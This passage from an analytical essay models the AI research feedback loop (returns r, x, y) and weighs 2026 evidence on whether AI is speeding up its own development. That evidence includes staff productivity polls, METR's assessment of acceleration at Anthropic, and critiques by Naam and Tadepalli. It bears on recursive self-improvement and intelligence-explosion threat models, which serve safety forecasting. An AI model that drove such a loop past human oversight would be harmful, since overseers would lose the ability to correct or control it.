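If r starts at 1.26 and falls by 0.03 with each doubling, progress is fastest after about three years and four months, when software is about 400 times better than at the start. Progress is then 2.2 times as fast as at the start, and it slows from there. If r instead stays at 1.26, progress in the model becomes infinite two months after the date of that peak.

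An initial r of 1.07 has little effect on the result if r changes even slightly over time. With an initial r of 1.89, progress could accelerate enormously even if r falls quickly, although training time and other delays would prevent the highest speeds in the table.

Drift also affects the estimates of r. An estimate calculated from a decade of data is an average over that decade, so if returns have been falling, the current value of r is lower than the estimate.

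Parameters can also drift upwards. If σ is above 1, researchers account for a growing share of research effort as their number rises, which strengthens the feedback.

### The first few doublings

The conditions for an explosion describe what happens as software improves without limit, and they can be a poor guide to the first few years.

Near the threshold exponent of 1, growth that reaches infinity looks almost the same at first as growth whose percentage rate slowly falls. Suppose software triples in the first year and its yearly gain is proportional to its current level, S, raised to the power 0.999, 1 or 1.001. After ten years, it has improved about 56,000-fold, 59,000-fold or 63,000-fold respectively. Only the last version reaches infinity, after about 910 years.

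The value of σ also matters little at first. With equal weights and fixed compute, the first doubling of the workforce raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and by 38% if σ is 0.7.

Differences in the ceiling can be just as misleading. Under the formula in Davidson's note for Forethought, the speed-up from extra researchers is at most 32 times when ρ is −0.2 and at most 1,024 times when ρ is −0.1. But if there are 100 times as many researchers, the speed-up is 6.0 times with the lower ceiling and 7.7 times with the higher one.

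Even when the long-run condition holds, progress may slow down at first. If σ is 2.58 and researchers start with half the weight, progress accelerates only after the workforce has grown about 9-fold at an r of 1.26, or about 77-fold at an r of 1.07. Gradual automation could therefore begin with a slowdown that observers mistake for the end of the feedback loop. A company that suddenly replaced a few thousand people with millions of AI researchers would pass both thresholds immediately.

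The same problem affects the count of explosions in Tadepalli's simulation. Judging from the spread of his results, about a third of the draws that count as explosions have returns between 1 and 1.2. In the first table, growth with such returns takes at least 4.6 years to become infinite, and possibly many decades. The 37% of draws that fail only the efficiency condition could still include a burst of rapid progress.

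## What data from AI companies say about the loop today

Companies could measure how strong the loop is now, even if nobody can say how it will behave in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues break its strength down into three quantities. Based on the values available in 2026, the loop seems too weak to sustain itself, but it is getting stronger.

### A condition with three terms

The condition follows a small improvement once around the loop. Software that is 1% better raises AI capability by y percent. Each extra 1% of capability raises research effort by x percent, and each extra 1% of research effort eventually yields r percent more software, where r is the returns to software. With human labour and compute fixed, progress accelerates if the improvement comes back larger than it started:

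r × x × y > 1

In the Jones equation, this means λxy has to exceed β. In the simplest version of the loop, doubling the software level doubles research effort, so xy is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Across models, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They treat every point as the same proportional gain in capability. On that assumption, y is about 6.5, and x is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point. A different scale would change x and y in opposite directions and leave their product the same.

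They set r at 1 because software, staff and chips have all roughly tripled each year. The value of y relies on the assumption that better software helps as much as more compute. That assumption fails if some algorithms need larger training runs.

With these values, x has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive. Equivalently, doubling the software level adds 4.5 points, which together have to roughly double research effort.

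### From a fourfold uplift to 9%

Nobody has measured x directly, so Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from reports by Anthropic's staff. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and staff have since reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which makes the product of the three terms 0.56, a little over half of the 1 needed for the loop. Reaching 1 would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

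The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Mythos Preview is a different model from Opus 4.8, so this gain doesn't correspond exactly to the 16 points. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about possible biases.

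Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true fourfold gain would leave Anthropic as well off as if it had no AI but every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, meetings included. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the article, thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

Other surveys and experiments suggest that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median technical worker reported working 3 times faster with AI, but the median reported gain in the value of the work was only 1.4 to 2 times. When METR timed experienced open-source developers in early 2025, AI made their tasks take 19% longer. In a February 2026 update, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the same group (interval: 38% less to 9% more). But METR thinks the true gain could be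 much larger, because the experiment missed some of the developers and tasks that AI may help most.

Research also needs experiments, so an uplift in labour raises research effort by a smaller factor. The table shows the size of this effect. In the last two rows, labour has the one-third weight that Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI. The last column uses Ho's best guess that software now improves tenfold a year, which raises r to 2.1.

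| Gain over 16 points | Research effort per point | r × x × y, software improves 3-fold a year | r × x × y, software improves 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, in all research inputs | 9% | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| Twofold, in all research inputs | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Fourfold, in labour only | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Twofold, in labour only | 1.4% | 0.09 | 0.20 |

Only one of the eight combinations exceeds 1. It assumes that staff are right about the fourfold gain, that AI raises the productivity of experiments as much as that of people, and that software improves much faster than the older estimates suggest.

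Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating x from spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, x equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much a better model is worth. Older data suggest that a model one point better is worth about as much as having 16% to 35% more copies of the current one. At the top of that range, x reaches 0.15 only if about half of all research spending goes to running AI. At the bottom, x would fall just short of 0.15 even if all research spending went to running AI. If the share were 20%, the product of the three terms would be 0.2 to 0.4.

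The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points raised productivity by about 19%, which is above the threshold. Even then, if the gain applied only to labour, the increase would be only about 6% a point.

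### Signs that the loop is strengthening

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Tests that the company repeats with different models show the trend more clearly.

In one test, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these figures don't mean that real training runs could speed up as much.

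Another test measures research judgement. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the person's choice. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

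Anthropic also let AI agents work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

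OpenAI reported in July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. If OpenAI spends its compute efficiently, the rise suggests that AI has become much more valuable to its researchers. But we can't tell how close x is to the threshold without knowing the current share. For example, if the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, x would still be 0.03 or less.

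Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal results give another rough value for x. Their compute multiplier, which compares AI's research judgement with that of the best human expert, has doubled about every three months and reached 2.3. Anthropic's models gained about one point a month between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. At that pace, each point makes experiments about 26% more valuable. If experiments have two-thirds of the weight in research, each point raises research effort by about 17%. If the models now gain two points a month, each point raises it by only about 8%.

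These values lie on both sides of the threshold, but they depend on small tasks with quick feedback. In addition, better judgement helps a company only once it exceeds that of the company's own researchers. If the trend held throughout, the multiplier passed 1 less than four months before it reached 2.3, so any such effect on research is very recent.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR's researchers studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They had access to scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, and spending on AI agents, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

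METR found that Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures by April 2026, and attributed it to reasoning models.

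*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports an acceleration of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and of 1.4 times if the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two more of METR's caveats. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

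In informal polls, employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort had really doubled while the models gained fewer than 4.5 points, the loop would have passed the threshold. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

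Anthropic's public estimates were more cautious. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August 2026 risk report that it did not yet believe AI made its research twice as fast. METR concluded that the report understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July.

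Progress can double in speed without the loop sustaining itself. Suppose that growing compute provided half of Anthropic's earlier progress and still provides the same amount. Software then has to improve 2.8 times as fast as before for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would have made software improve about 2.4 times as fast.

If λ is 1, this requires 2.4 times as much research effort, or about 6% more per point over 16 points. With r at 1, the product of the three terms is then 0.36. If λ is 0.5, research effort has to rise about sixfold and the product is 0.72. Both products are below 1, but they are again averages and could understate the loop's present strength.

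Karthik Tadepalli, whose model separates efficiency from capability, thinks AI explains less of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), he argues that when researchers become more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. METR's finding about training compute does not rule this out. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling effective labour speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both speeds it up by 100%. On that calculation, AI labour alone provides less than half of the gain.

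It is fair to say that AI also caused the rest of Anthropic's growth, because the company would not have bought so much compute for less productive researchers. But a software intelligence explosion has to happen on the chips that already exist.

### Reasons to think the loop is still weak

Decrypt reported in October 2026 that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. In late November, The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true, because if ideas get harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep progress steady.

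The technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in a September 2026 guest post on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. This means a product between 0.1 and 0.2 in the three-term condition. The table gives nearly the same range if AI helps only with labour and software triples each year. The loop is then about 5 times too weak with a fourfold gain and about 11 times too weak with a twofold gain.

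Naam's range is therefore reasonable, but it is sensitive to both assumptions. If software improves tenfold a year, the same gains leave the loop only 2.5 to 5 times too weak. If those gains also came entirely within the last 8 points, the loop is only 1.3 to 2.5 times too weak.

Naam relies mainly on evidence of how much AI can do without help. OpenAI's records show that, without human intervention, its models completed only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July's results were similar to the average. Benchmark scores suggest that this length is about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Naam also cites an Anthropic chart in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none of them autonomously.

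These figures are a strong argument against full automation in the near future. An AI that succeeds at 86% of short tasks would complete ten in a row without help only 22% of the time. The figures are weaker evidence about x, because an assistant that needs frequent correction can still save researchers a lot of time. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as this kind of assistant. The lack of improvement at OpenAI may also be misleading if researchers gave better models harder tasks of the same length.

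According to noahpinion's summary, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each further unit of progress requires more research spending. They conclude from an economic model of the loop that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule one out, since r can exceed 1 even when β is positive. Part of the increase in resources needed for each step may come from how people measure progress. Each point on the Epoch index takes about 17% more effective compute than the one before, so equal steps would need more and more resources even if software research never got any harder.

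The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to improve at research as suddenly as it did at mathematics, because both reward persistence and connections between neighbouring fields, and both let AI check its answers. He estimates that an automated researcher could do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, by working ten times as fast and never stopping. But if compute were fixed, the extra researchers would still have to share the same experiments. His comparison with mathematics is more convincing for research that takes little compute to check than for new training methods that need large runs.

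### Figures that companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could share to replace the guesses in this calculation. The most useful items for each term are:

| Term | Present estimate | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research, r | 1, or about 2 if software improves tenfold a year | Training compute for models since 2024, including post-training; yearly research spending, with the shares for staff, experiments and running AI |
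| Response of research effort to capability, x | No direct measurement; rough estimates of 1% to 9% per point | Trials that give some researchers better AI than others; the share of technical advances that AI produced; results of AI working alone on real training problems |
| Response of capability to software, y | 6.5 | Efficiency gains measured in training runs of several sizes |

Staff numbers would be more useful if companies separated researchers from engineers and other employees. Total spending would also need to be adjusted for prices, because chips get cheaper while wages don't.

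An AI company could measure x directly in a trial, by giving some teams a new model and others an older one. If the models were one point apart, a gain of 9% a point would be hard to distinguish from one of 15%. If they were five points apart, 9% a point would raise research output by 54%, while 15% a point would double it. The trial would also have to last long enough to include experiments, since faster coding alone would be weak evidence that research as a whole had sped up.

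Anthropic already has many of these figures, since METR saw them, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and could show other developers how to go faster. He also said Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis of its speed of progress.

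Most of the inputs to the calculation are spending shares and growth rates, which would reveal less about Anthropic's methods than the details of particular improvements would. But companies would have to update these figures often, because an estimate of x from one generation of models may be too low for the next.
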